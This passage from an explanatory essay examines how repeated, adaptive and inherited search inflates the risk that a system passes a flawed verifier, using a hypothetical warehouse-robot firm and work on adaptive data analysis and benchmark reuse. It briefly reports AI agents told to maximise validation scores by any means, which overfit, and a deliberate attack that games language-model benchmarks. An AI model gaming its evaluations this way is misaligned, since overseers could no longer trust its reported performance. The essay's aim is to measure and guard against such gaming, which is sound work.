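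Medical statisticians have a related problem when a clinical trial measures several correlated outcomes. Zaslavsky and Chen derive corrections from the distribution of the largest test statistic, for normal data with a known covariance matrix. The warehouse firm has no such matrix for verifier errors. It can calculate the correlation between scores, but two controllers may score alike because both are good, so a high correlation is little evidence that they exploit the same fault. The firm also cannot learn from a thousand scores how candidates behave together at a threshold that one in 100,000 crosses.

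If the firm could rely on the normal model and the correlation of 0.75, its break-even count would rise from 1,000 trials to about 135,000. No regulator should accept the higher count on the basis of an assumption about tails that nobody has observed.

### The raw count is still an upper bound

The firm can get a valid bound without knowing how the trials are correlated. The ceiling for independent draws also holds for K trials with any correlation, because the expected number of false passes is Kε either way, and the chance of at least one false pass cannot exceed that expected number.

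The chance of at least one false pass reaches Kε only if false passes never coincide. Independent trials have a lower chance because their false passes sometimes coincide.

The bound requires every trial to have a rate of ε. Editing the prompt to include an instruction such as "keep the robot moving whenever possible" might produce controllers that exploit the simulator's generous floor more often than the original prompt does. Similar prompts can therefore have different rates, even when the overall scores hardly change. If the rates differ, the assessor has to add them up or multiply the highest by K.

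### Grouping similar trials

The trials in a real search rarely form one family with a single correlation. López de Prado and Lewis point out that variants of one strategy usually resemble each other closely, while different strategies do not, so a formula that uses one average correlation gives a biased count. They instead sort the trials into clusters and count the clusters.

Their algorithm turns each correlation into a distance, √(½(1 − ρ)), so that similar trials lie close together. It then compares trials by their distances to all the others, which makes the result less sensitive to any one noisy correlation. A standard clustering method, run from several random starts, sorts the trials into every number of clusters from two to one fewer than the number of trials. The algorithm keeps the grouping in which trials most consistently lie nearer to their own cluster than to the nearest other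 cluster, then tries to improve the weaker clusters.

López de Prado and Lewis tested the clustering algorithm on artificial data with 20 to 160 trials and a known number of clusters, using 1,000 random examples for each combination. It frequently found the correct number, with some outliers. These examples had high correlations within clusters and low correlations between them, which is the pattern the algorithm is designed to detect. The 1,000 prompt edits have no such pattern, and because the algorithm starts at two clusters, it could not group them into a single family.

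Clustering suits the firm's 40 runs of 20 checkpoints better, but even a perfect clustering can understate the risk. Suppose checkpoints from the same run have a correlation of 0.75 and those from different runs have none. Under the normal model, each run is then 13 times as likely as a single checkpoint to contain a false pass at the 1 in 100,000 threshold. The 800 checkpoints therefore count as about 520 independent trials, and the risk is 52 in 10,000. A perfect clustering would produce 40 clusters, which implies a risk of only 4 in 10,000. The participation ratio gives 68 trials. The average-correlation formula gives 786, because most pairs of checkpoints come from different runs and pull the average down to 0.018.

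López de Prado and Lewis recommend their count for estimating both the expected maximum and the chance of at least one false positive. For events as rare as the firm's false passes, using it to estimate that chance is safe only if the trials in each cluster are nearly identical.

Clustering also requires detailed records of the failures. In finance, the algorithm needs the full series of returns from every discarded strategy. The warehouse firm would need each discarded controller's score on each of the same simulated shifts, because correlations can't be calculated from one overall score per controller. López de Prado and Lewis say that researchers commonly hide, underreport or fail to track their trials, for reasons ranging from negligence to fraud. *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) calls disclosure of the discarded results the key to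 the problem. *Backtesting*, a paper on discounting Sharpe ratios after many tests, includes the number of tests among the inputs that need judgement. Clustering can only reduce the recorded count, so an assessor has to estimate the number of unrecorded trials in other ways.

### When every trial shares one flaw

Trials can also resemble one another because they all depend on the same fault in the verifier. Suppose the simulator might overstate grip, and every controller the firm builds brakes so late that it needs the extra grip to pass. Then either all 1,000 candidates are false passes or none is, so choosing among them doesn't change the risk, which is ε whether the firm makes one trial or 1,000. Normal scores with a correlation below 1 cannot represent this case, because their rarest threshold crossings hardly ever happen together.

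The selection problem disappears, but ε becomes much harder to establish. It is now the probability that this simulator has the flaw, which the firm can't estimate by counting candidates inside the simulator. To show by counting alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 simulators have such a flaw, the firm would need to check about 300,000 comparable simulators and find no flaw in any of them. A braking test on a real floor would be much more informative, because a single controller that fails it exposes the flaw in all the controllers.

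Less extreme cases combine both problems. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator has a flaw that makes 1 in 1,000 candidates a false pass, and that without the flaw there are no false passes. On average, ε is still 1 in 100,000. If the flaw exists, 1,000 otherwise independent trials have a 63% chance of including a false pass, so the overall risk is at most 0.63%. More trials could raise this limit toward 1%, but not above it.

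That looks acceptable, but it depends on the 1% estimate. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, the same search carries a risk of up to 3.2%, about three times what the regulator allows, and this may not show in the scores. Multiplying ε by the raw count still gives a valid bound, 5% in this case, but only if the assessor knows that ε is 5 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

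## Counting trials that learn from earlier scores

Multiplying ε by the number of trials assumes that every trial has a false-pass rate of ε. That is reasonable if the firm writes down all 40 controllers before it looks at any score. Most engineers instead look at a score, guess what caused it, and change the next controller accordingly. Prompt tuning works the same way, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the system whose score a developer reports then depends on the benchmark examples. In such an *adaptive search*, the later candidates no longer come from the base distribution, and a few trials can exert as much selection pressure as a great many trials fixed in advance.

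Suppose the controller has 20 on/off settings, which makes 2^20, or 1,048,576, versions. The simulator wrongly accepts exactly one unsafe version, and each version is equally likely to be that one. An engineer who scores 21 versions at random has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. But suppose each setting that matches the unsafe version raises the score a little. The engineer scores one version, then flips the settings one at a time, scoring the result after each flip and keeping the flip if the score rises. After 21 trials, the engineer is certain to have the unsafe version.

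The example is contrived, since real scores rarely lead so directly to a fault, but sometimes they do. The evolutionary algorithm followed the scores and overflowed the aircraft-cable simulator almost immediately.

### Fixing the candidate and drawing the test at random

ε is a statement about a random candidate, and nobody knows the distribution of the 21st candidate in an adaptive search. The way round this is to fix the candidate and treat the test as the random draw.

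Suppose the firm calls a controller unsafe if it strikes someone in at least 1 in 1,000 simulated shifts, and accepts a controller only if it strikes nobody in a randomly drawn batch. An unsafe controller passes a batch of n shifts with probability at most 0.999^n. With about 11,500 shifts, this bound, β, is 1 in 100,000. The firm's ε is the same number, but β is a stronger guarantee because it has to hold for every unsafe controller, and ε only for an average draw.

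Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show what happens to β when an engineer reuses the batch. The possible searches form a tree. The engineer's first controller is the same whatever the batch contains. After one yes/no answer the engineer builds one of two second controllers, after two answers one of four, and after k answers one of at most 2^k. An engineer with fixed habits could in principle write out the whole tree before the batch is drawn. Each controller on the tree has at most a β chance of being unsafe and passing, so the chance that the search ends on such a controller is at most 2^k·β.

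This holds however clever or dishonest the engineer is. If the engineer makes some choices by flipping a coin, it holds for every possible outcome of the flips. But the tree may depend on the batch only through the k bits, so the argument doesn't cover an engineer who has already seen the shifts.

The same 20 answers can therefore add very different amounts of selection pressure. If the firm fixes 20 controllers in advance and keeps the best, the search has 20 possible results, which counts as 4.3 bits. If the firm instead uses 20 yes/no answers to guide the search, it can end on any of 1,048,576 controllers, which counts as 20 bits, a factor of about a million.

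For the warehouse firm, testing 40 controllers fixed in advance gives a risk bound of 4 in 10,000. If the firm instead uses 40 yes/no answers to steer its search, there are about a trillion possible outcomes, and the bound is worthless. Nine such answers give a bound of 0.51%, and ten give 1.02%, just over the regulator's limit. Numerical scores raise the bound faster. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so the bound is 0.1% after one score and 10% after two.

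The firm can offset some of this with a longer test. Every 693 extra shifts halve β, which compensates for one more bit. A batch of about 32,300 shifts would keep the risk at 1 in 100 even after 40 yes/no answers.

Drawing a new batch for every controller works better still. Each controller is then fixed before its batch is drawn, so it has at most a β chance of being a false pass on that batch. Over 40 rounds, the chance of any false pass is at most 40β, whereas the earlier bound doubles 40 times. The firm has to simulate every controller anyway, so the new shifts require no extra simulation. This approach is much less attractive for tests on real data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) note in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that fresh data are usually costly, and that splitting one dataset among m adaptive analyses leaves each with about an m-th of it.

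New shifts still don't help with the simulator's fixed errors. For those, the random draw has to be the errors made in building the simulator, and β becomes the chance that those errors let this particular controller pass. In the earlier example, 1 in 1,000 candidates would exploit a possible flaw, and even 1,000 independent trials could miss it. A search whose scores lead towards the flaw could find it with about ten yes/no answers, bringing the overall risk close to its 1% ceiling.

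### Max-information

Counting the endings of a tree works when the answers are short. For other kinds of feedback, such as scores with noise added, Dwork and colleagues define *max-information*. The max-information between the test and the developer's choice is the smallest k for which learning the choice never makes any test more than 2^k times as likely as before. By Bayes' rule, k is the same if we instead measure how much more likely learning the test makes any choice.

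Their theorem is that if the max-information is k, then

P(bad pair of test and choice) ≤ 2^k · P(the same, had the developer chosen without this test).

Any pair can count as "bad", including an unsafe controller and a batch that passes it. The selection factor is the same comparison applied to candidates alone, and k corresponds to the selection bits.

The bits add up across successive steps because the factors multiply. Suppose Monday's answers make any bad pair at most four times as likely, and Tuesday's answers make it at most another four times as likely, whatever happened on Monday. Together they make it at most 16 times as likely, which is four bits, two from each day. Five such days use 10 bits and take the firm just past its limit. Only new looks at the test use bits. An engineer can plot, argue about or think about old answers for a month without using any more.

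A short transcript doesn't by itself keep max-information low. If a yes/no question has the answer yes for only one test in a billion, a yes makes that test a billion times as likely as before. Dwork and colleagues therefore also define an approximate max-information, which adds a small slack δ to the right-hand side of the theorem, and prove that it is at most log2(number of possible transcripts/δ). For nine yes/no answers, this version gives a risk of 14%, while counting transcripts directly gives 0.51%. An assessor who can count transcripts should do so, and use max-information only for searches that mix several kinds of feedback.

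### When most answers are no surprise

The firm's 40 yes/no answers count as 40 bits if every answer could have gone either way, but often the developer knows what to expect. Suppose a developer runs 100 checks, expects a pass each time, and agrees to receive no more answers after the first surprise. Only 101 transcripts are possible, one with no surprise and one for each place where the first surprise could come, so the checks count as 6.7 bits instead of 100.

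The saving shrinks quickly as the number of allowed surprises grows. With at most three surprises in 100 checks, there are 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 possible transcripts, or 17.3 bits. At the firm's β of 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.1% with one surprise allowed, 5.1% with two, and over 100% with three. With 40 checks, the firm could allow two surprises (821 transcripts, 0.82%) but not three (10,701 transcripts, 10.7%).

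Someone has to set the allowance for surprises before the search starts. A firm that met one surprise but would have continued after five has to count every transcript it would have accepted.

### Average error and rare failure

Most research on adaptive search concerns average scores, where the damage grows more slowly. In *Preserving Statistical Validity*, Dwork and colleagues study how large a test set must be to estimate many averages accurately. Its size must grow with the logarithm of t for t models fixed in advance, but may have to grow in proportion to t if the models are chosen adaptively and the developer sees the raw averages. The error on a test set of size N is therefore about √((log t)/N) in the fixed case and up to √(t/N) in the adaptive one. For 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, these errors are 2.6 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constants.

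In their holdout-reuse paper, the same group generated labels by coin flip and 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the labels. A simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, then combined 500 of them into a classifier by vote. No classifier can beat 50% accuracy on such data, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out set, which the analyst had used for only one round of choices.

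These are results about the worst case. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, look for a figure that depends on what the developer actually does. If T is the estimate the developer picks, φ the noisy measured values, and σ the spread of the noise (whose tails must be no heavier than a normal curve's), then the average gap between the chosen estimate's measured and true values is at most

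σ·√(2·I(T; φ)).

Here I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice and the noisy values. It measures how much the choice depends on the noise.

For 40 equally good controllers with independent noise, I is log 40 and the bound is 2.7σ, not far above the 2.2σ that luck adds to the winner's score. Choosing at random from the top four lowers the bound to 2.1σ. If one controller is far better than the rest, the developer picks it regardless of the noise, so the information and the bias are close to zero. In Russo and Zou's simulation of 1,000 estimates, only one of which had a real signal, the bias fell as that signal grew. Choosing by a criterion unrelated to the noise adds no bias, however much of the dataset it uses. These results match how data analysis feels in practice much better than a factor of 2^k does.

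However, a bound on average bias does not limit rare failures. Suppose a search has a 1% chance of ending on a simulator exploit, which inflates the score by the full length of the scale, and otherwise ends on an accurate score. The average inflation is only 1% of the scale, but the 1% chance of an exploit already uses up the regulator's entire tolerance.

Mutual information is a KL divergence, so it has the same weakness that KL had for best-of-n. Dwork and colleagues show that if a bad event would have probability δ without any peeking, k bits of mutual information can raise that probability as high as k/(2·log2(1/δ)). For the firm's δ of 1 in 100,000, a third of a bit can raise it to 1%, and 5.3 bits can raise it to 16%.

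### Limiting what the developer learns

If each answer can double the risk, one remedy is to give the developer less informative answers. Dwork and colleagues propose two ways to do so. In one, Thresholdout, the developer has a training set and asks about averages on a hidden holdout set. If the two averages agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, Thresholdout returns the training average, so the developer learns only that they agree. If they disagree, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Only questions that expose overfitting use up the budget, so the developer can ask an enormous number of others. On the coin-flip data, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy within about 0.04 of the true accuracy. When 20 attributes carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

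SparseValidate suits the warehouse firm better because it accepts any yes/no question about the test and doesn't need averages. It sets a limit on the developer's questions and a smaller limit on failed validations, and stops answering when either is reached. An assessor could hold the simulated shifts and answer only "pass" or "fail". The firm would tune its controllers on its own shifts and submit those it expected to pass. This procedure puts the counting of surprises into practice, and with 40 submissions and two permitted failures it gives the 0.82% bound above.

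The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed in 2015 for machine-learning competitions, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, reduce its feedback to a single bit that indicates whether the submission improved. They allow 50 submissions and at most seven improvements on 5,000 validation examples. The margin of error is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh.

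Blum and Hardt also thought the Ladder might explain why ordinary benchmarks stay reliable, because researchers mostly react only to convincing new records. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, show that this explanation weakens when a benchmark has several criteria. A model that sets no overall record may still be best under some weighting of the criteria, so researchers have reason to react to many more submissions. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set has to grow with √k, as it does when the developer can ask for any average.

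Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attack submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, kept those that received favourable feedback, and combined them by vote. With feedback on every criterion, the final system ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials on average. With only overall records published, this happened in 49% of trials. The attack is deliberately hostile, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in normal development. But a verifier that reports collisions, near misses, speed and energy use separately also gives the firm's engineers feedback on each criterion.

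### What happens when people reuse benchmarks

Evidence from ordinary machine learning suggests much less overfitting than the worst case allows. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, and accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. But the models largely kept their ranking, which suggests that accuracy fell because the new images were somewhat different, not because researchers had overfitted to the old ones. The same year, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting. Dwork and colleagues had written in 2015 that Kaggle's final scores frequently revealed such overfitting, citing individual competitions and forum discussions. The later survey deserves more weight because it is systematic.

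In a more direct test, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each of 1,200 searches, they chose the best of 30 random configurations twice, once by validation score and once by test score. Tuning on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by up to about 1.6 points on two of the smaller benchmarks. It made no difference in nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches, almost always because both methods chose the same configuration. The top-ranked model never changed. These results don't cover adaptive search, because random search doesn't use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. Fregonara and colleagues say that guided methods could produce larger gaps.

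Bertran and colleagues tested adaptive search by having AI agents improve models on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, with a validation score after every round. Validation and holdout performance stayed close throughout. The agents did as well or slightly better when they got only the Ladder's single bit of feedback.

Bertran and colleagues think the reason is that successful strategies are short. They compressed each improved strategy into a 32-token prompt and gave it to a fresh agent without access to the validation data. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent came within 5% of the original score or beat it. When they instead gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result exceeded the holdout result by more than 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Fresh agents given a 128-token description reproduced none of those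 38 scores, but reproduced 58 of the other 64.

An assessor could adapt this test by asking a separate team to rebuild the controller from a short description, without showing them the verifier's scores. This would catch a controller fitted to the quirks of particular shifts. It probably wouldn't catch one that exploits the simulator's generous floor, because even a short description could include the instruction to brake late.

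### Why good average accuracy does not rule out rare false passes

The one-bit Ladder shows the difference between the two problems most clearly. By the seventh improvement, 50 submissions allow about 14 million possible transcripts. This only doubles the margin of error for average accuracy, because the margin grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of transcripts. But the probability of a rare false pass can grow with the number of transcripts itself, and 14 million times 1 in 100,000 is far above 100%.

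Short strategies don't solve this either. A single token chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 already multiplies the firm's β enough to reach 100%. This is too strict, since engineers choose from a much smaller set of sensible options, as Bertran and colleagues note about their own bound. But the firm would have to specify that set in advance.

The benchmark studies also could not have detected false passes at the rates that matter here. They measured average accuracy, which one disastrous choice in a thousand searches would barely change. Even if somebody had checked all 1,200 of Fregonara and colleagues' searches and found no disaster, this would show with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 400. A hundred Kaggle competitions without a disaster would show only that it was below 3 in 100, which is more than the regulator tolerates. To support its figure of 4 in 10,000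 by counting alone, the warehouse firm would need about 7,500 comparable searches, each ending in a controller that somebody had tested on a real floor and found safe.

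## Knowledge carried over from earlier projects

The warehouse firm starts work on a second robot, and this time its file lists only three runs. Counting only those runs, the ceiling on the risk is 3 in 100,000. But the engineers started from the default settings of their first robot, which were the best of 2,000 that they had scored in the same simulator. All three new controllers were therefore produced with settings selected in an earlier search. The two factors multiply, as they did for the braking and vision modules, so the ceiling is 3 × 2,000 × ε, or 6%, which is six times what the regulator tolerates.

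Carrying over much less knowledge can also matter. In the first project, the count of 40 recorded runs could grow 25-fold before the bound reached 1 in 100. If all 40 runs started from settings that had already beaten 24 others in the same simulator, that earlier selection accounts for the whole 25-fold increase.

### Defaults, copied code and tacit knowledge

A firm normally has a written record of its default settings and prompt templates, but not of the trials that produced them. Copied code also lacks a record of the trials behind it, and it can add new selection each time somebody runs it. Fregonara and colleagues list several widely used codebases that select a model on the same data they use to report its accuracy. The official PyTorch example for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, scores the model after every pass through the training data and keeps the best checkpoint.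 The code for RoBERTa, a language model, also keeps the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and reports that accuracy on the same examples.

Developers also carry over *tacit knowledge*, which is what they know how to do but have not written down, and perhaps could not. An engineer may always avoid a certain phrase in prompts, or lower the learning rate for a particular simulator, without remembering the scores that led to the habit.

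Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, showed how much of this knowledge can be missing from a written record. He studied how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and he later interviewed staff at five North American ones. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories learned through visits, telephone calls and moves of staff. Four of the 12 main transfers of information he traced involved somebody moving for a long period.

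Secrecy explains part of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always showed that its authors had done the work but never enabled anyone else to do it. But builders also left out details because they did not know those details mattered. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins describes people who worked from a circuit diagram and naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

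Likewise, a developer's run log can be accurate and complete for the current project and still omit a habit the developer formed from thousands of earlier scores.

### Description length as the count

Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, propose counting the bits needed to describe a model, because nobody could count all the trials behind a modern one. Their method needs no record of earlier trials. They were concerned with ImageNet, which researchers had used in tens of thousands of papers without refreshing it since 2012. Each published model carried some information about the test images, and later models inherited it.

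The length of a description depends on what its reader already knows. Arora and Zhang imagine an expert referee who, like Rip van Winkle, fell asleep when the test set was created. The referee knows everything humanity knew then and nothing discovered since. A model's *description length* is the fewest bits this referee would need to reproduce the model's result.

The description can simply say "Train with momentum 0.9" because researchers had studied momentum, a way of smoothing training steps, well before 2012. It has to spell out Batch Normalization, a method of rescaling a network's internal signals, because researchers invented it later and it may have become popular by raising scores on benchmarks like ImageNet.

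The referee retrains the network from new random starting weights, and the recipe has to work for most of them. The network's millions of trained weights therefore add nothing to the description, since the referee gets equivalent ones by retraining on the training data. A team that needs a particular random seed has to include it in the description.

Arora and Zhang count the bits in English text in two ways. The first is 1 bit per character, based on estimates of how predictable English is. The second is 10 bits per word, assuming a vocabulary of 875 words is enough, as it is for the controlled English of aircraft maintenance manuals. They turn equations into graphs of variables and operations. The graph for batch normalization has 12 nodes and 12 connections. The connections take 60 bits and the meanings of the nodes take 33, which they round to about 100. They describe network layouts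 in the same way, and the sequence of layers in ResNet-152, a 2015 image classifier, takes 86 bits.

Their theorem concerns a test set of N randomly drawn items. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model with a description length k of at most C bits has a true error rate no higher than p, where p solves

p = p̂ + √(2 ln 2 · p(1 − p) · (k + log2(C/δ)) / N)

and p̂ is the error rate on the test. The referee knows nothing about the test items, so we can imagine somebody drawing them after the referee has read the description. For any one model, the chance that the test understates the error by a given margin shrinks exponentially as N grows. At most 2^k models have a description of k bits, so the proof multiplies this chance by 2^k, as the argument about transcripts did. It then allows each possible length an equal share of δ.

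ResNet-152 had a test error of 4.49% on 50,000 images, where an error means that the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses. Arora and Zhang set δ at 5% and C at 5,000 bits, and obtained these bounds on its true error:

| What the referee knows | 1 bit per character | 10 bits per word |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 426 bits, bound 7.39% | 556 bits, bound 7.89% |
| Not AlexNet | 729 bits, bound 8.49% | 1,032 bits, bound 9.49% |

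ResNet-152 inherited parts of its training and testing procedure from AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. AlexNet's developers had worked on the 2010 data, and their paper was due before the 2012 contest began, so the referee could plausibly have known about AlexNet. Counting this one inherited design, rather than treating it as already known, adds 303 or 476 bits to the description length, depending on the convention. All four bounds are still informative. The formula would give 4.96% with a description length of zero, so the full description adds between 2.4 and 4.5 percentage points.

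These figures are a historical example, and a language model can now act as the referee. Bertran and colleagues compressed an AI agent's strategy into a short prompt for a fresh agent. A fresh agent given no description matched only the first round of the original search, so the prompts did carry useful information. But the model already knew about techniques more recent than the language data in the experiment. One prompt named two of them, "Muon" and "QKnorm", which Arora and Zhang's referee would have needed explained. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may also have memorised parts of the validation data during pretraining, which a count of the prompt's tokens would miss. They suggest using data newer than the model's training cutoff. A private simulator that the warehouse firm built after that date would meet this condition.

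### Why a safety bound cannot afford hundreds of bits

The bound for ResNet-152 can allow for 426 bits because the test has 50,000 items and the bound concerns an average. A fixed model with a true error of 7.39% has at most about a 1 in 10^133 chance of having an error of 4.49% or less on the test. Multiplying that chance by 2^426, a number with 129 digits, still gives only 1 in 100,000.

The warehouse firm's bound starts at 1 in 100,000 and reaches the regulator's limit after about ten bits. The instruction "brake late" takes ten bits at 1 bit per character. At 10 bits per word it takes 20, which pushes the bound above 100%.

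A longer test would reduce chance noise. If "unsafe" still means a strike in at least 1 in 1,000 shifts, about 300,000 simulated shifts without a strike would keep the bound at 1 in 100 even after 426 bits. A firm with a fast simulator might be able to run that many, but the extra shifts would not reduce the simulator's fixed errors. The firm therefore has to show that most of what its engineers know did not come from the simulator's scores.

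### Which knowledge is free

Knowledge adds no selection pressure if the verifier's mistakes could not have influenced it. This includes anything the team learned from the real world or knew before the verifier existed. Knowledge from this verifier's scores has to enter the bound once, either as bits or through a new measurement of ε.

Arora and Zhang consider only a discovery's date, so any discovery made after the test set was created adds bits, whatever its source. A safety bound doesn't need to be that strict. If the firm ran braking tests on a real floor last month, the results depend on tyres and concrete, not on the simulator's faulty grip. But the firm also has to show how it chose which real-world knowledge to use. Its engineers might collect 50 braking techniques from forklift drivers, score them all in the simulator and adopt the best. That choice has a selection factor of 50 because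 it relied on the verifier, even though the techniques came from the real world. With 40 runs as well, the ceiling is 2%.

The date is still a good default when nobody can trace why a team adopted something. Batch normalization may well be a sound idea that would have succeeded without ImageNet, but nobody can now separate its merits from the effect of the ImageNet scores.

To count inherited knowledge as bits, an assessor starts with the ε of a team that has never seen a score and multiplies it by the factor for the earlier search. For the second robot, this gives the 6% ceiling. The assessor can instead measure ε again, on controllers that the informed team produces before it sees any new scores. If the new rate is 1 in 10,000, the ceiling for three runs is 3 in 10,000. The new rate already includes the effect of the earlier search, so multiplying it by 2,000 as well would count that search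 twice and give 60%.

A new measurement works for tacit knowledge because it includes the engineers' habits without anyone having to list them. It requires a lot of testing, though. For a project with 40 runs, the new ε has to be below 1 in 4,000. To show this with 95% confidence by counting alone, the firm would need about 12,000 fresh controllers with no false passes, and it would have to test every accepted one on a real floor. The engineers must not see the results while they are choosing a controller, or the measurement becomes another search.

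Counting bits is easier if the firm knows how many alternatives its defaults beat. This method also works for tacit knowledge if an outside team that has never seen the scores can rebuild the controller from a written description. If the team succeeds, any habits missing from the description were unnecessary. However, the bound covers only the rebuilt controller, so the firm should deploy that one. Bertran and colleagues note the same limitation for their own compressed strategies. The early TEA lasers would have failed this test because no one could build one from a written description alone.

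### Revised verifiers, new employees and published recipes

The rule is harder to apply when the verifier changes between projects. If the firm improves its simulator, knowledge from the old scores must still be counted for every fault that the two versions share. Suppose ε for the new version is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of it due to shared faults, and the firm makes 40 runs from settings that were the best of 1,000 in the old version. If the other faults favour these settings no more than any others, the ceiling is 40 × (1,000 × 1 in a million + 9 in a million), or 4.0%. The ceiling would be 0.04% if the simulator were treated as new and 40% if it were treated as unchanged.

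The firm will rarely know what share of the faults survived. ImageNet gives some idea of how much inherited progress can depend on a verifier's errors. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected more careful labels for ImageNet's validation images and rescored about 19 existing models.

A gain of one percentage point on the old labels went with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half, but only 0.51 points among the more accurate half.

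The leading models had partly learned the biases of the old labels. A photograph of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor and a keyboard too, but ImageNet allows only one label. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match the official one about 30% of the time, while two leading models matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of progress on ImageNet came from exploiting such biases. Researchers' choices may not have caused all of this, because the training labels had the same biases and models could learn them directly. Arora and Zhang's bound would not reveal the problem either way, since it assumes that the labels are correct.

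Revising a verifier can also be selection. If the firm adjusts the simulator whenever a favourite controller fails, and stops once it passes, it has searched for a lenient simulator. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark challenges and, after each round, using the old one only for validation. The firm could similarly keep a second simulator, built by different people, and hide its scores from the engineers until the final check.

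A new employee who has never seen a score brings no selection pressure, but will probably use the team's templates from the first day, and their controllers will then carry the same inherited factor as everyone else's. Somebody who joins from a rival that used the same simulator also brings the results of the rival's search. Collins adds in his 1985 book *Changing Order*, quoted on the web page *Collins*, that nobody built a TEA laser with help from a "middle man" who had not built one. For tacit knowledge, then, an assessor should ask mainly about people who ran earlier searches themselves, although anyone can bring default settings.

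How much a newcomer's knowledge increases the factor depends on how the firm uses it. If the firm and the rival each have a recipe that was the best of 1,000, and the firm adopts the better one, the factor is 2,000. If the firm combines the braking settings from one with the vision settings from the other, the factor can reach 1,000,000. If the newcomer worked on a search that the firm has already counted, the factor doesn't change.

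Published recipes raise the same issue on a larger scale. If ten laboratories each score 1,000 recipes in the same simulator, and the firm copies the best one they publish, a single run has a ceiling of 10%. Even perfect records at the firm would not show the laboratories' trials. Laboratories that learned from earlier scores may have applied more selection pressure than one would expect from their number of trials.

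Description length can limit the correction for unlogged trials even if the laboratories never reveal how many they ran. If the published recipe amounts to choosing one of eight braking strategies that textbooks listed before the simulator existed, the correction factor is at most 8. The ceiling for forty runs that use this recipe is 0.32%. But a recipe with five numerical settings, each with ten possible values, has 100,000 versions, so the limit is too large to be useful.

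### The objection that designs come from insight

Many engineers will object that they found their design by understanding the problem, not by selection, and that they gained this understanding through their failed attempts. Counting those attempts as random draws seems to misdescribe how engineers work.

The objection is partly right. An engineer who works out a braking distance from mass and friction, and would keep it regardless of the simulator's score, has used no bits from that score. This agrees with Russo and Zou's result that a choice unrelated to the noise adds no bias. Insight also reduces the number of designs that need scoring. If understanding real floors narrows 1,000 possible designs to three, the selection factor is only 3.

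People who have made something work are often wrong about why it works. The builders of an improved TEA laser told Collins that they had added trigger wires to disturb the electric field. The discharge improved, but not for the reason they had expected. One builder had four mutually contradictory theories of how the lasers worked. Another laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which one group found impossible. Two other groups built working lasers, one with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates and the other with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

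The lasers worked despite these mistaken explanations because the builders tested them in the world. The warehouse engineers instead test their ideas in a simulator. After hundreds of scores, they may understand the simulator very well and conclude that a loaded robot can safely brake late. They have learned something real about the simulated floor, but it came from the verifier's error, so the safety bound has to account for it.

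An assessor can ask what the engineers would have done if the design had scored badly. If they would have tried something else, the score influenced their choice, and the alternatives belong in the count. The engineers can provide more convincing evidence by writing down a stopping distance for the real floor before anyone measures it. The robot should stop roughly where they predicted if their insight is about tyres and concrete, but it will slide further if their insight is about the simulator.

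## Why recorded search budgets are too low

A developer's *search budget* is the number of trials, or the amount of compute, that the developer reports using to find the final system. The warehouse firm reports 40 runs. Even if that report is honest and the engineers carried over nothing from earlier projects, the true number of trials could still be 30 times higher, because the file contains only the runs that a person or a script saved.

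### How trials go missing

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists 31 choices that researchers can revisit after seeing how an experiment on a language model turned out. They fall into seven categories: the model, the tools and memory around it, the prompt, the experimental design, the processing of responses, the analysis and the reporting. The list is meant for behavioural experiments, but most of it applies to the warehouse firm too. (The firm's numbers below are invented.)

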